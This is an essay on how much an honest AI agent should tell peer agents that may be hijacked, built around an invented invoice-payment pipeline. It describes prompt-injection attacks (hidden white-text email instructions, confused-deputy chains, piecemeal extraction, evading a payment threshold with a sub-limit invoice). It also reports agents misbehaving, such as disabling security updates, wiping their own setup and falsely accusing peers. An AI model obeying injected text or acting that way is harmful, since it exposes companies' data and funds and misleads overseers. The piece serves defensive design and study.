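# Should an honest AI agent limit what it tells other agents that may be compromised?

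## What an open agent gives away, and how a bad peer can use it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Organisations have begun to run several agents together, each with its own job, in what is called a multi-agent system. The agents have to pass one another tasks, data and reasoning to get anything done. When an agent shares all of this freely, other agents can build on its work and catch its mistakes, but the information is just as useful to an agent that an attacker has taken over. People therefore disagree about how much an honest agent should tell the others.

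### Who can talk to whom

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or changes to a shared environment. Disclosure is a problem only because some information is private; if every agent saw everything, none would have anything to give away. The definition covers both closed teams built for a single task and open systems, where agents serve different owners with competing aims. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, counts agents as separate if others can write to each of them separately. Two agents can therefore run on the same underlying model, while a planner, a critic and a checker that all work inside one agent count as one.

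The topology of a system is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which. He, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, represent it as two sets for each agent, those it may receive messages from and those it may send messages to. Three patterns are common. In a coordinator-worker system, one agent splits up the task, assigns the parts and collects the results, and the workers may never message each other. In a peer-to-peer system, any agent can message any other. In a hierarchy, coordinators manage other coordinators.

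The pattern of who can message whom limits how far a disclosure can travel. If workers can write only to their coordinator, the coordinator ends up knowing nearly everything, so it is the worst agent to have compromised. If every agent can write to every other, no single agent needs to know as much, but one hijacked agent can question all the others. He et al. report that, in earlier experiments, tree-shaped and random networks withstood message tampering better than chains and fully connected networks.

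Messages are one of several routes by which private information can leak. In *AgentLeak*, a test suite for privacy leaks, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) distinguish seven channels: the final output shown to the user, messages between agents, inputs to tools, outputs from tools, shared memory, logs, and files the system leaves behind. They class messages and shared memory as internal channels, which users do not normally see. In a healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Checking only the confirmation would have missed this leak. Across their tests, messages between agents leaked more often than final outputs.

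El Yagoubi and colleagues list the sensitive fields in each scenario (the "vault", V) and pick out the few that the task requires (the "allowed set", A). A leak occurs when any field in V but outside A appears in a channel, either verbatim or in words close enough in meaning to pass a threshold. For example, a scheduling agent is allowed to know a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. This strict standard treats over-sharing, meaning disclosure of more than the recipient's task requires, as a leak even when every agent in the system is loyal. It is therefore a good measure of what a bad peer could collect but a poorer measure of harm done, a difference the researchers acknowledge.

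### An invoice pipeline with a hijacked member

Suppose that a company pays its suppliers with the help of five agents:

- The coordinator takes instructions from the finance team and hands out the work.
- The mail agent reads what suppliers send and writes back to them.
- The matching agent compares each invoice with the order behind it.
- The ledger agent keeps the accounts: what the company owes, what it has paid, and the bank details of every supplier.
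- The payment agent prepares transfers, and a person in the finance team approves any above a set limit.

The four workers can also message one another directly, so the system is partly coordinator-worker and partly peer-to-peer. The company is invented, but its set-up resembles a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber-security agencies. In that scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

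In the invoice pipeline, an email arrives with an invoice attached and, in white text on a white background, instructions to gather the company's records on the account and send them to the return address. The mail agent follows them. This is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two, so anyone who can add text to the stream can try to give the model instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes almost the same case, in which a hidden prompt in a phishing email causes a mail-reading agent to download malware.

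AI developers try to train this weakness out of their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says the model should treat instructions inside an email as information about the email and take instructions only from its principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. A mail agent that always did this would be safe from the white letters. The one in the pipeline failed to, and it now tells the ledger agent that an invoice does not add up and that it needs "full context" to resolve the problem.

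The mail agent is the ledger agent's peer, meaning another agent in the same system with no authority over it. The coordinator does have authority, because it passes on the finance team's instructions. Anthropic's document treats a coordinating agent as acting as a principal to the agents it directs, and says the coordinator should treat what those agents send back as information rather than instructions. (Yang and colleagues use "principal" differently, for every agent in a system.) The ledger agent has no duty to obey the mail agent, but it has a reason to help, because the finance team wants its invoices paid.

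A bad peer may be compromised or misaligned. A compromised agent is one that an outsider has gained influence over, as the email's sender has here. A misaligned agent pursues goals that its principals did not intend, which can happen without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts. The agency also warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, a source of harm that already has legitimate access and appears to be working normally.

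The two kinds of bad peer would probably use the ledger agent's answers differently. A compromised agent reports to an outside attacker, who would most obviously want bank details and passwords. Clearing the injected text from its memory may be enough to restore it. A misaligned agent may have no use for bank details, and gains more from knowing how the other agents will check its work. If several agents run on the same model, they may share the flaw.

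### Telling and believing

Honesty means not asserting falsehoods and not trying to create false beliefs. Openness means volunteering information, or giving it when asked. An agent can be honest without being open. In an example from Anthropic's document, an airline instructs its customer-service assistant not to discuss the current weather. A sensible new employee with that instruction would tell a customer who asked that they cannot discuss it. Under the same document, Claude should be honest with the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. By this standard, the ledger agent may refuse the mail agent's request, but it may not reply that the records do not exist, or send half the file and present it as complete.

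What an agent tells others (disclosure) is separate from what it believes or obeys (credulity). Many known attacks on multi-agent systems exploit credulity. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrates one in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*. A user asks for a summary of a web page, and the coordinator passes the job to a web-surfing agent. Text on the page induces that agent to hand code to a third agent, which runs it. The firm calls such agents "confused deputies" because someone who lacks their powers can persuade them to use those powers. He et al. add that most current frameworks let agents act on one another's messages without checking them.

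How often injected instructions work depends on where they enter the system, though. In one study, He and colleagues tested a pair of banking agents, a planner that wrote out the steps and an executor that carried them out, using two small, now dated OpenAI models. Instructions injected into the planner's input achieved the attacker's aim in 87 to 92% of runs, and instructions added after the executor had finished did so in about 96%. Instructions injected into the hand-over from planner to executor succeeded in at most 11% of runs.

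An agent that is careful about which instructions it obeys can still reveal too much. The ledger agent can do damage just by answering a question, even if it follows no rogue command and believes no lie about the accounts.

An agent that takes a peer's stated purpose on trust will tell it more, and the more an attacker learns about a system, the more believable its next message can be. Trail of Bits points out that attackers can often retrieve an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, which helps them direct orders at specific agents behind it.

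The security company AppOmni reported a related weakness in Now Assist, an AI product from the business-software firm ServiceNow. By default, the product's agents could discover one another and work as a team, which helped make it possible for an attacker to carry out unauthorised actions by planting text where one agent would read it. Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on cloud software, said in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) that this wasn't a bug in the AI and was expected given certain default settings.

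### Four kinds of disclosure

What an agent can give away falls roughly into four kinds, and a bad peer gets something different from each.

The most obvious things an open agent can give away are data and credentials. He et al. note that a compromised agent can get confidential data from its peers without access to the databases, so a company that blocks its mail agent from the accounts can still leak them if another agent shares their contents with it. Leaking credentials, such as passwords and access keys, is worse. It threatens integrity (results stay correct) as well as confidentiality (information reaches only those allowed to have it), because whoever holds a key can change the records. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that look legitimate.

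An agent that refuses to reveal a piece of information may still reveal it when the request is worded differently. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a set of live agents. One researcher asked an agent for the social security number in one of its owner's emails, and the agent refused. When the researcher asked for the full email instead, the agent sent it with the social security number, bank account and medical details unredacted. The researcher was a human stranger rather than a peer agent, and the study was designed to show that such failures occur, not to estimate how often. Still, a peer's request for "full context" resembles the request that worked, because it covers all the sensitive information without naming any.

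An agent that shares its plans and reasoning can show a bad peer when an attack would go unchecked. If the ledger agent explains that it compares a supplier's bank details with the file only on invoices above 5,000 euros, a bad peer can avoid the check by sending a false invoice for 4,900. Shared reasoning can also expose sensitive data. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Green and others, which found that reasoning models often put users' sensitive data into their intermediate reasoning even when the final answer seemed safe.

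An attacker who learns an agent's instructions, tools, permissions and position in the system can tell which agent can move money, which agent that one listens to, and what a normal message between them looks like. Yang and colleagues list attacks designed to extract this information, including one that recovers a system's prompts, tools and architecture and another that works out its topology. They count such leaks as breaches of confidentiality in their own right.

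A2A (Agent2Agent), a widely supported protocol that Google published in 2025 for delegating work between agents, is designed to limit what agents reveal to each other. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that it assumes the agent on the other end is opaque, with its tools, memory, model and internal plan hidden. Each agent publishes a card stating who it is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The card has to be public so that other agents can find the agent and give it work. The protocol also allows an agent to describe its tools in the text of a message, so an agent can still reveal what is hidden by default.

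Suspicions about peers are the oddest of the four, because the person who most needs to hear them may be reading the same channel as the suspected agent. A hijacked agent that learns it is suspected knows that it has to change its behaviour, and perhaps which slip gave it away. It can also make its own accusation first.

Suspicions can also be mistaken. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told an agent a made-up password in confidence, then pressed it to delete the email, and the agent wiped its own mail setup. After it posted publicly about the episode, another agent put it on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, even though the researcher had given it the password herself.

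### What the ledger agent could answer

The ledger agent has not seen the email. It has only a plausible request, from a colleague it deals with every day, about an invoice that may well be wrong. Anthropic's document permits suspicion of another agent once it is clearly adversarial, but the ledger agent has no clear sign that this colleague is. It could reply with anything from a single figure to the whole file.

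| Reply | What it contains | What the email's sender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare total | The sum that the company owes this supplier | Very little beyond the size of the account |
| Open items | Numbers, dates and amounts of the unpaid invoices | Enough to forge a convincing invoice or reminder |
| Supplier record | The open items, plus payment history, contacts and the bank account on file | Enough to pose as the supplier and ask for payment to a new account |
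| Record with reasoning | The supplier record, plus the checks that the invoice failed, the approval limit and the date of the next payment run | A guide to the size and timing of an invoice that no human will look at |
| Complete file | All suppliers' bank details, plus the ledger agent's instructions and any password it holds | The means to defraud every supplier's account, and possibly a way into the database |

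With any of these, the ledger agent could also ask what the information is for, say that it is leaving something out, or tell the coordinator or the finance team about the request. How much the mail agent legitimately needs depends on what is wrong with the invoice. The total may be enough if the supplier only added it up wrong, but a suspected duplicate requires the open items.

The hijacked mail agent is not very dangerous by itself. Trail of Bits uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together let an attacker steal information: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send messages out. The mail agent needs the last two to do its job. If the ledger agent shares private data in a reply, the mail agent has all three.

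If the ledger agent refuses to send the complete file, the mail agent can still ask for it in parts. It can request the total on Monday and the date of the last payment on Tuesday, and put other questions to the matching agent in between. The ledger agent sees only the questions sent to it. Yang and colleagues describe research in which several views of a system, each permissible alone, revealed protected information when combined.

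## The case for telling peers only what they need

When the mail agent asks for "full context", a security engineer would ask what the mail agent needs to settle the query, not whether it is honest. The ledger agent should send only that. This lets a loyal mail agent do its job and leaves a hijacked one with little to pass on. Supporters of restriction want agents to treat every peer this way, including peers that have never given cause for suspicion.

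### Least privilege and need-to-know

The principle is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the rule of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access the job requires, in order to limit damage. A program that can reach only one file can ruin or reveal only that file, whether the cause is a bug, a careless operator or an attacker, and the designer doesn't have to guess which it will be.

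Saltzer and Schroeder also describe confinement, in which a borrowed program can use data but cannot release it. The company cannot confine the mail agent this way because the agent's job includes writing to outsiders, so the company has to control what information the agent receives.

Governments apply much the same rule to people. In the United States, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for their official duties. The first two conditions amount to a clearance, which officials grant in advance. The third, need-to-know, must be checked for each document by whoever holds it, who must also confirm who is asking and whether they have a clearance. The ledger agent is in the same position when the mail agent writes to it.

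A few senior officials can also set up special access programmes for information under exceptional threat. These are compartments open to a small number of people, and a clearance alone is not enough to get in. Someone who betrays a compartment can reveal only what is in it.

Under the same need-to-know rules, agencies must make information as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions for access. In an emergency that threatens lives, officials may also inform people who do not meet those conditions, provided that they reveal as little as they can and report the disclosure promptly. Sensible need-to-know rules for AI agents would presumably need a similar exception.

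### Insiders with valid access

Passwords, clearances and identity checks do little to stop insiders, because insiders pass all of them. Two American cases show how much information one insider can take.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army private working as an intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied classified files and gave them to the website WikiLeaks. At a hearing published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2012), Senator Susan Collins put the total at some 260,000 diplomatic cables and 90,000 intelligence reports. Manning did not have to break in, because the files were on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret material, which had between 400,000 and 500,000 users. *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), by two of the department's officials, listed the large amount of data on the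 network with "little or no access controls" among the main causes of the leak.

Ferguson told the senators that the Defense Department "took a risk" in war zones so that troops could move information quickly. The users had passed background checks, and the department focused mostly on outside intruders. Collins also asked why an analyst in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to the job. Patrick Kennedy of the State Department replied that it shared its cables with 65 agencies and left each to control what its own staff could see. In effect, the State Department relied on the Defense Department to apply need-to-know, while the Defense Department relied on clearances. An agent that sends data to a peer takes the same risk as the State Department, because it then depends on the peer's controls.

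The government then tightened access. The Defense Department disabled copying to discs and memory sticks on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines, and put the rest under strict controls, such as requiring two people to be present. It also began issuing smart cards to tie each request for data to a named person. The State Department took its cable database off the network. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011) describes a possible replacement in which cleared staff could search the subject lines of cables but would have to request the full text through their own agency. In October 2011 President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order, agencies were also working to match each user's access to their role.

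Nine months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, began downloading its files in bulk. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) puts the total at more than 1.5 million documents and finds that none of his methods required advanced skills. Two of his tools were standard download programs that the agency kept for its administrators. He also searched colleagues' personal drives and persuaded several of them to hand over their credentials. The volume set off no alarm because his job involved moving large numbers of files. When a fellow administrator asked why he was using so much storage, he gave an explanation that fit the job.

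The committee's report is hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him or speak directly with any of his co-workers, but its account of his vetting is still informative. A routine background check in 2011 found nothing against him, although a later review judged the check incomplete. He also passed a polygraph in 2012, after a first attempt was inconclusive.

The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the theft or stopped it. It named automatic detection of misused download tools, blocks on removable media for staff who did not need them, and a rule that two people must approve any transfer to such media. The NSA drew up 40 measures and told Congress in 2015 that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 and found that the agency had carried out two effectively and two in part,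 and had failed to carry out the other three effectively. One of those three was a plan to reduce the number of people with privileged access. The agency had no reliable count of them at first, and once it had one, the number kept rising. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported the findings after the government declassified the audit.

The NSA replied that no single measure could remove the threat but that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk. The audit doesn't show whether this is true, because it tested only whether the agency had put the measures in place, and prevented leaks can't be counted. The committee was also judging with hindsight, since it already knew which controls Snowden had bypassed. The two cases are strong evidence that broad access lets one person take a great deal of information, but weaker evidence that an organisation can narrow access once its staff depend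 on it.

### Zero-trust design

Network engineers have applied the lesson about insiders in an approach called zero-trust design. Older networks guarded their boundary and trusted whatever was inside it. Designers of zero-trust systems assume that an attacker may already be inside, so these systems check each request separately for who is asking and what they are asking for, regardless of where it comes from.

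In the invoice pipeline, the mail agent would pass any identity check, because it is the mail agent. A more useful check is whether its current task calls for the data it requests. In 2011, Takai and Ferguson expected technology to establish who was asking for what, but thought it would be hard to define the department's many roles and decide what each should see. Although they could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, a general intelligence analyst would need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job.

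AI agents differ in the same way. The matching agent does one narrow job, so its designers can list the fields it needs. A general-purpose assistant is more like the intelligence analyst. If its tasks could involve any kind of information, it may be allowed to see nearly everything even under least privilege.

### A threshold for disclosure

A simple calculation captures the engineers' reasoning. Suppose that an agent is deciding whether to give a peer one piece of information. Let p be the probability that the peer is compromised, B the benefit if the peer is sound, and L the loss if it is not. If the agent says nothing, it gains and loses nothing. If it discloses, the expected result is

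(1 − p) × B − p × L

The agent should disclose only if this is above zero, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L)

If the possible loss equals the benefit, disclosure is worthwhile as long as the peer is more likely sound than not. If the loss is 50 times the benefit (B = 1 and L = 50), disclosure is worthwhile only if the chance that the peer is compromised is below 1/51, or about 2%. The agent should then withhold the information even from a peer it is 97% confident is sound. An agent can therefore have reason to restrict what it tells peers it trusts when the possible loss is much larger than the benefit.

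The formula also gives a reason to use need-to-know as a rule of thumb. When the peer's task does not require the information, B is close to zero and so is the threshold, so the agent should withhold the information without having to estimate p. This is a considerable advantage because small differences in p can change the answer near the threshold. If L is 50 times B, an agent should disclose if it puts p at 1% and withhold if it puts p at 3%, but few agents could tell those two cases apart.

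All three quantities are hard to estimate. Schroeder de Witt writes that the trade-offs of security and privacy against performance are still unknown for agents that interact freely, especially in ordinary language. B is probably the easiest to underestimate, because an agent often can't tell in advance which detail will help a peer or let it catch a mistake. The formula also leaves out any harm done by silence and any useful work a compromised peer does with what it learns. For example, a hijacked mail agent might well sort out the invoice while it copies the records.

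### Exposure grows with the number of recipients

An agent that posts a message to a shared channel trusts everyone who reads it. If each of ten peers independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 35 peers, it is just over 50%.

The same calculation applies to larger networks such as SIPRNet. Even if only one cleared user in 100,000 would ever leak, a network of 400,000 cleared users would have a 98% chance of containing at least one leaker.

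A larger audience also brings larger benefits if everyone in it can use the information. But if only one agent needs it, telling ten adds risk without adding benefit. With B = 1 and L = 50 again, but a 1% risk for each peer, telling only the agent that needs the information has an expected value of about +0.5. Posting it where all ten can read it raises the chance of a leak to nearly 10%, and the expected value falls to about −3.8. On these figures, an honest agent should answer its peer directly and keep the answer out of shared memory.

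All of this treats the agents' failures as independent, but an instruction that hijacks one agent may hijack every other agent that runs on the same model. In the extreme case, where the ten peers are either all sound or all compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is only 2%. In an intermediate case, a shared flaw has a 1% chance of compromising all ten, and each agent also has a separate risk of about 1%. Each agent's total risk is still about 2%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is between 10 and 11%.

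If a single leak ruins a secret, shared weaknesses therefore make wide disclosure less dangerous than one would expect from the 18% figure. But they are much worse for integrity, because the nine agents that could have noticed a failure in the tenth may fail along with it, leaving no sound agent to check the payment.

Agents can also infect one another. An attack is then as likely to get in somewhere as it is with independent agents, and the damage spreads as widely as it does with identical ones. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a single poisoned input copied itself from agent to agent until all of them produced what the attacker wanted. Using models from different companies may not restore independence. The paper cites work in which one malicious string of text broke the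 safety training of several companies' chatbots, though those chatbots are now old.

An agent that tells its peers little exposes less information if one of them is compromised, but it can still be infected by a message it reads. Ko and colleagues note that such attacks often persist even when agents do not share all their internal state.

### What the ledger agent should send

Suppose the mail agent suspects a supplier of billing twice for the same delivery. The table applies the threshold to each item the ledger agent could add to its reply. The gains and losses are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

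| Added to the reply | Gain if the mail agent is sound | Loss if it is compromised | Share only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total owed to the supplier | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Unpaid invoices, with numbers, dates and amounts | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| The supplier's bank account and contacts | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Payment checks and the approval limit | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| Other suppliers' details and any password | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

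If the ledger agent puts the risk at 2%, it should send only the total and the unpaid invoices. The mail agent only needs to check whether the same delivery appears twice, and it can do that with these two items. If the risk were 20%, perhaps because a wave of poisoned invoices had reached other companies that week, the ledger agent should withhold the list of unpaid invoices too. The last two rows do not depend on the risk.

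Often the ledger agent can help without sharing its data. If the mail agent needs to check the bank account on an invoice, the ledger agent can compare it with the account on file and answer yes or no. Kennedy had a similar idea for diplomatic cables, since an analyst can learn from a subject line alone that a relevant cable exists.

If the mail agent insists that it needs the bank details themselves, the ledger agent can refer the request to the finance team. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the need is real. Referring requests delays the work and interrupts the finance team, and a team that gets twenty a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

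The table is least reliable against an attacker who asks for a little at a time, because the loss from a single fact depends on what the attacker already has. For example, the date of the next payment run is harmless alone but useful to someone who has the list of unpaid invoices. The ledger agent can record its own answers and raise its estimate of L as they accumulate, but it can't account for what the matching agent has disclosed.

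### How AI agents differ from human insiders

Some of the differences weaken the case for restriction. Manning and Snowden both exploited gaps in monitoring, whereas the company can record every message its agents exchange. If someone or something reads those logs, the company may detect a leak sooner and can work out afterwards exactly what got out.

The company can also reset an agent. If it clears the mail agent's memory after every batch of email, a hijacking may last minutes, whereas Snowden collected files for most of a year. But a reset cannot recover data that has already left the company, and an agent can send a file much faster than Manning could copy one to a disc.

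The case is also stronger for agents than for people because punishment is less of a deterrent. People who handle secrets know that they can go to prison for leaking them, and governments count on that. In answers to the Senate published by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), Takai and Ferguson said that merely knowing about the new monitoring would deter "willful mischief". A hijacked agent has no career or liberty to lose. The attacker behind it might fear prosecution, but may be in another country or impossible to identify.

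Attacks on AI agents are also easier to reuse than attacks on people. An attacker who finds wording that hijacks one mail agent can send it to every company that uses the same product, while a spy who recruits one analyst has to start again with the next.

Human loyalty also tends to change slowly, which gives colleagues and investigators some chance to notice. Snowden had quarrelled with managers two weeks before the mass downloads began. The mail agent, by contrast, was not compromised until it opened the email with the white text, so a background check that morning would have found nothing wrong.

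## The case for openness among agents, and the price of withholding

Supporters of openness want agents to share their work by default and withhold something only for a specific reason. They accept that a compromised agent can misuse what it learns, but they think agents that tell each other little will make more mistakes, notice fewer of them, and make it easier for a dishonest agent to deceive the others. A background check can't catch an agent that is hijacked by an email later, but another agent might if it can see what the hijacked agent is telling everyone else.

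### Comparing accounts

Suppose the hijacked mail agent wants the company to pay a forged invoice. It tells the matching agent that the supplier has reissued an old invoice, and tells the ledger agent that the invoice covers a new delivery. Both stories are plausible. The two recipients could expose the lie by comparing messages once, but under strict need-to-know they have no reason to, because neither needs the other's messages to do its job. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers.

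If the mail agent has to post in a channel that all five agents read, it must give them all the same account, and that account has to fit both the delivery records and the payment history. Openness also makes honest mistakes easier to catch. A matching agent that sees only the total can't point out that the ledger agent has entered a delivery twice.

The threshold for disclosure in the case for restriction leaves this out, because it assumes that an agent loses nothing by staying silent. Let C be the loss that silence causes whether or not the peer is sound, for example because an error goes unnoticed. The agent should then disclose if

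p < (B + C) / (B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 50, the threshold was about 2%. If silence causes a loss of C = 5, the threshold rises to 6/51, or about 12%. If silence causes as much loss as a leak, the agent should share however likely it thinks it is that the peer is compromised. Two engineers who agree about the risk of hijacking can therefore still disagree about disclosure because they assign different values to C.

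### A duty to share

The best-known argument against need-to-know comes from the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, which called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on everything the government knows. Sometimes an agency held useful information and nobody asked for it. In January 2000, for instance, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. In other cases, agencies sent information only through restricted channels, or the rules forbade them from sharing it when someone asked.

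The commission traced these failures to an assumption behind need-to-know, that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also criticised the incentives, because officials risked criminal or administrative penalties for sharing too much but faced no punishment for sharing too little. The commission wanted agencies to stop feeling that they owned the information they had gathered and to accept a "duty to the information", meaning a duty to make it available. A developer who tests agents for leaks but never for withholding useful information would recreate the same incentives.

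The commission proposed that a report's writer separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, and send out the facts first, in the most shareable form that was still meaningful. Anyone who needed more could ask for it. Access would depend on the network's rules, and each query would be recorded. In the invoice pipeline, the ledger agent could post that an invoice appears to bill a delivery twice, withhold the bank details, and log any request for them.

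The commission judged with hindsight, as the House Intelligence Committee did in Snowden's case, and each body studied only one kind of failure. Investigating an attack reveals facts that nobody passed on, while investigating a leak reveals access that nobody needed, so neither kind of inquiry shows how often the opposite policy would have failed. Six years later, Manning copied files from a network that had the wide access the commission wanted but few of the controls.

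### Designs that don't depend on secrecy

Some secrets matter only because a design is weak. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in two articles on military ciphers that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the cipher works. Its security must lie in the key, which users can change if someone steals it. The 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that gave supporters of restriction the rule of least privilege also includes open design among its principles.

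Kerckhoffs's principle fits the system's set-up (its instructions, tools, permissions and topology) better than it fits the other three kinds of content that an agent can give away. It also covers the part of an agent's reasoning that describes its checks. Kerckhoffs would presumably have replaced the ledger agent's 5,000-euro threshold for checking bank details rather than hidden it. The agent could compare the details on every invoice, or on a random selection of small ones, and explain the rule to anyone who asked.

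The principle gives no reason to share data or credentials. A password is a key, and the suppliers' bank details are what the system is supposed to protect. The principle also doesn't apply to suspicions about peers, because they concern a particular case rather than the design.

Even for the set-up, the principle supports openness less than it may seem to. Petitcolas, who has put Kerckhoffs's articles online, points out that the designer has to treat the method as public but doesn't have to publish it. The company can plan for an attacker who has read every agent's instructions and still keep them private. At present it has good reason to do so. A good cipher withstands an enemy who knows everything except the key, but language models do not reliably resist injected instructions, so an attacker who knows how the agents work will probably get further than one who doesn't.

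### What silence gives away

Economists have a different argument for openness, which is that withholding information can itself be informative. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not misstate it, but may leave the box unlabelled.

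If buyers at first treat an unlabelled box as average and pay for 50 apples, any seller with more than 50 does better by labelling the box. Buyers notice that unlabelled boxes now hold at most 50 apples, so they pay for 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then label theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Vague labels fail in the same way. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

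Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume that any withheld fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

Unravelling could help honest agents find a bad peer. Suppose the matching agent asks the others which outside addresses they have written to that day. If every honest agent answers, a refusal stands out. But if agents routinely decline such questions under a need-to-know rule, a hijacked agent can decline too and attract less suspicion.

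Honest agents can also reveal something by refusing to share information. If the ledger agent usually sends the supplier record but today sends only the total, the mail agent may infer that it is under suspicion. An agent that withholds the same items from everyone avoids this problem.

Real agents do not meet several of the conditions that the economists rely on:

- **Nobody lies.** The hijacked mail agent doesn't have to refuse. It can send a false list of addresses.
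- **Checking is free.** A buyer can count apples. The company can check a list of addresses against its mail log, but it has no comparable way to check an agent's account of its own reasoning.
- **The listener knows what the speaker knows.** Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. An agent often has no idea what its peers have seen, so it can't notice that they have left something out.
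- **Silence has one explanation.** Agents may keep quiet because someone told them to, or because their output has no place for an explanation.

Two experiments illustrate the last problem. *Trilemma* (2026) put groups of five agents through the same scenarios with no, moderate or strict confidentiality instructions. Agents disclosed one kind of personal information in 71% of cases without such instructions, 29% under moderate ones and 1% under strict ones, though admissions of being unprepared showed no such trend. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents whose memory of a user's wishes conflicted with a procedure they were supposed to follow. In 876 of the 887 runs where an agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, it produced no text alongside the call, and a peer would have been wrong to take this silence for concealment.

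The unravelling also stops early if sellers have to pay even a small amount to disclose. Suppose that labelling a box costs the seller the value of 10 apples, and that every number of apples is equally likely. A seller with 20 apples gets 10 after paying for the label. Without a label the seller also gets 10, the average for boxes that hold 20 or fewer. Sellers with fewer than 20 therefore stay silent. If a label costs 50 apples, nobody labels anything, and the buyer learns nothing from silence. The risk of a leak can deter an agent from sharing in the same way, so its peers should infer more from a refusal to share something harmless than from a refusal to share a password.

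### Facts that stay with one member

A group can make a bad decision because its members don't share what they know, even when all of them are honest and nobody has asked for secrecy. Stasser and Titus (1985) studied this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, using what psychologists now call a hidden-profile task. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a version with three people and two candidates. Between them, the three people know four points in favour of candidate A and three in favour of candidate B. Each person knows all three points for B but only two for A, one that everybody knows and one that nobody else knows. Each therefore leans towards B, although the group's combined information favours A.

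Groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information, but rarely when each decisive fact stayed with a single member, as Collins notes in *Group deliberation*. Stasser and Titus attributed this to discussions that dwell on what everyone already knows and what supports members' existing views.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents must choose among three destinations in an emergency. All four know that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter. Only one knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and only one other knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts count against the tunnel, but the agent that knows about the truck can't see why it matters.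 If it followed need-to-know, it would see almost no benefit in mentioning the truck and say nothing. The 9/11 Commission raised the same objection to deciding in advance who needs a fact.

Across 15 models, groups of agents reached the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67%. Human groups also did poorly on three of the tasks, with 38.5% right after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

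To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 92.6% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but they had failed to share them.

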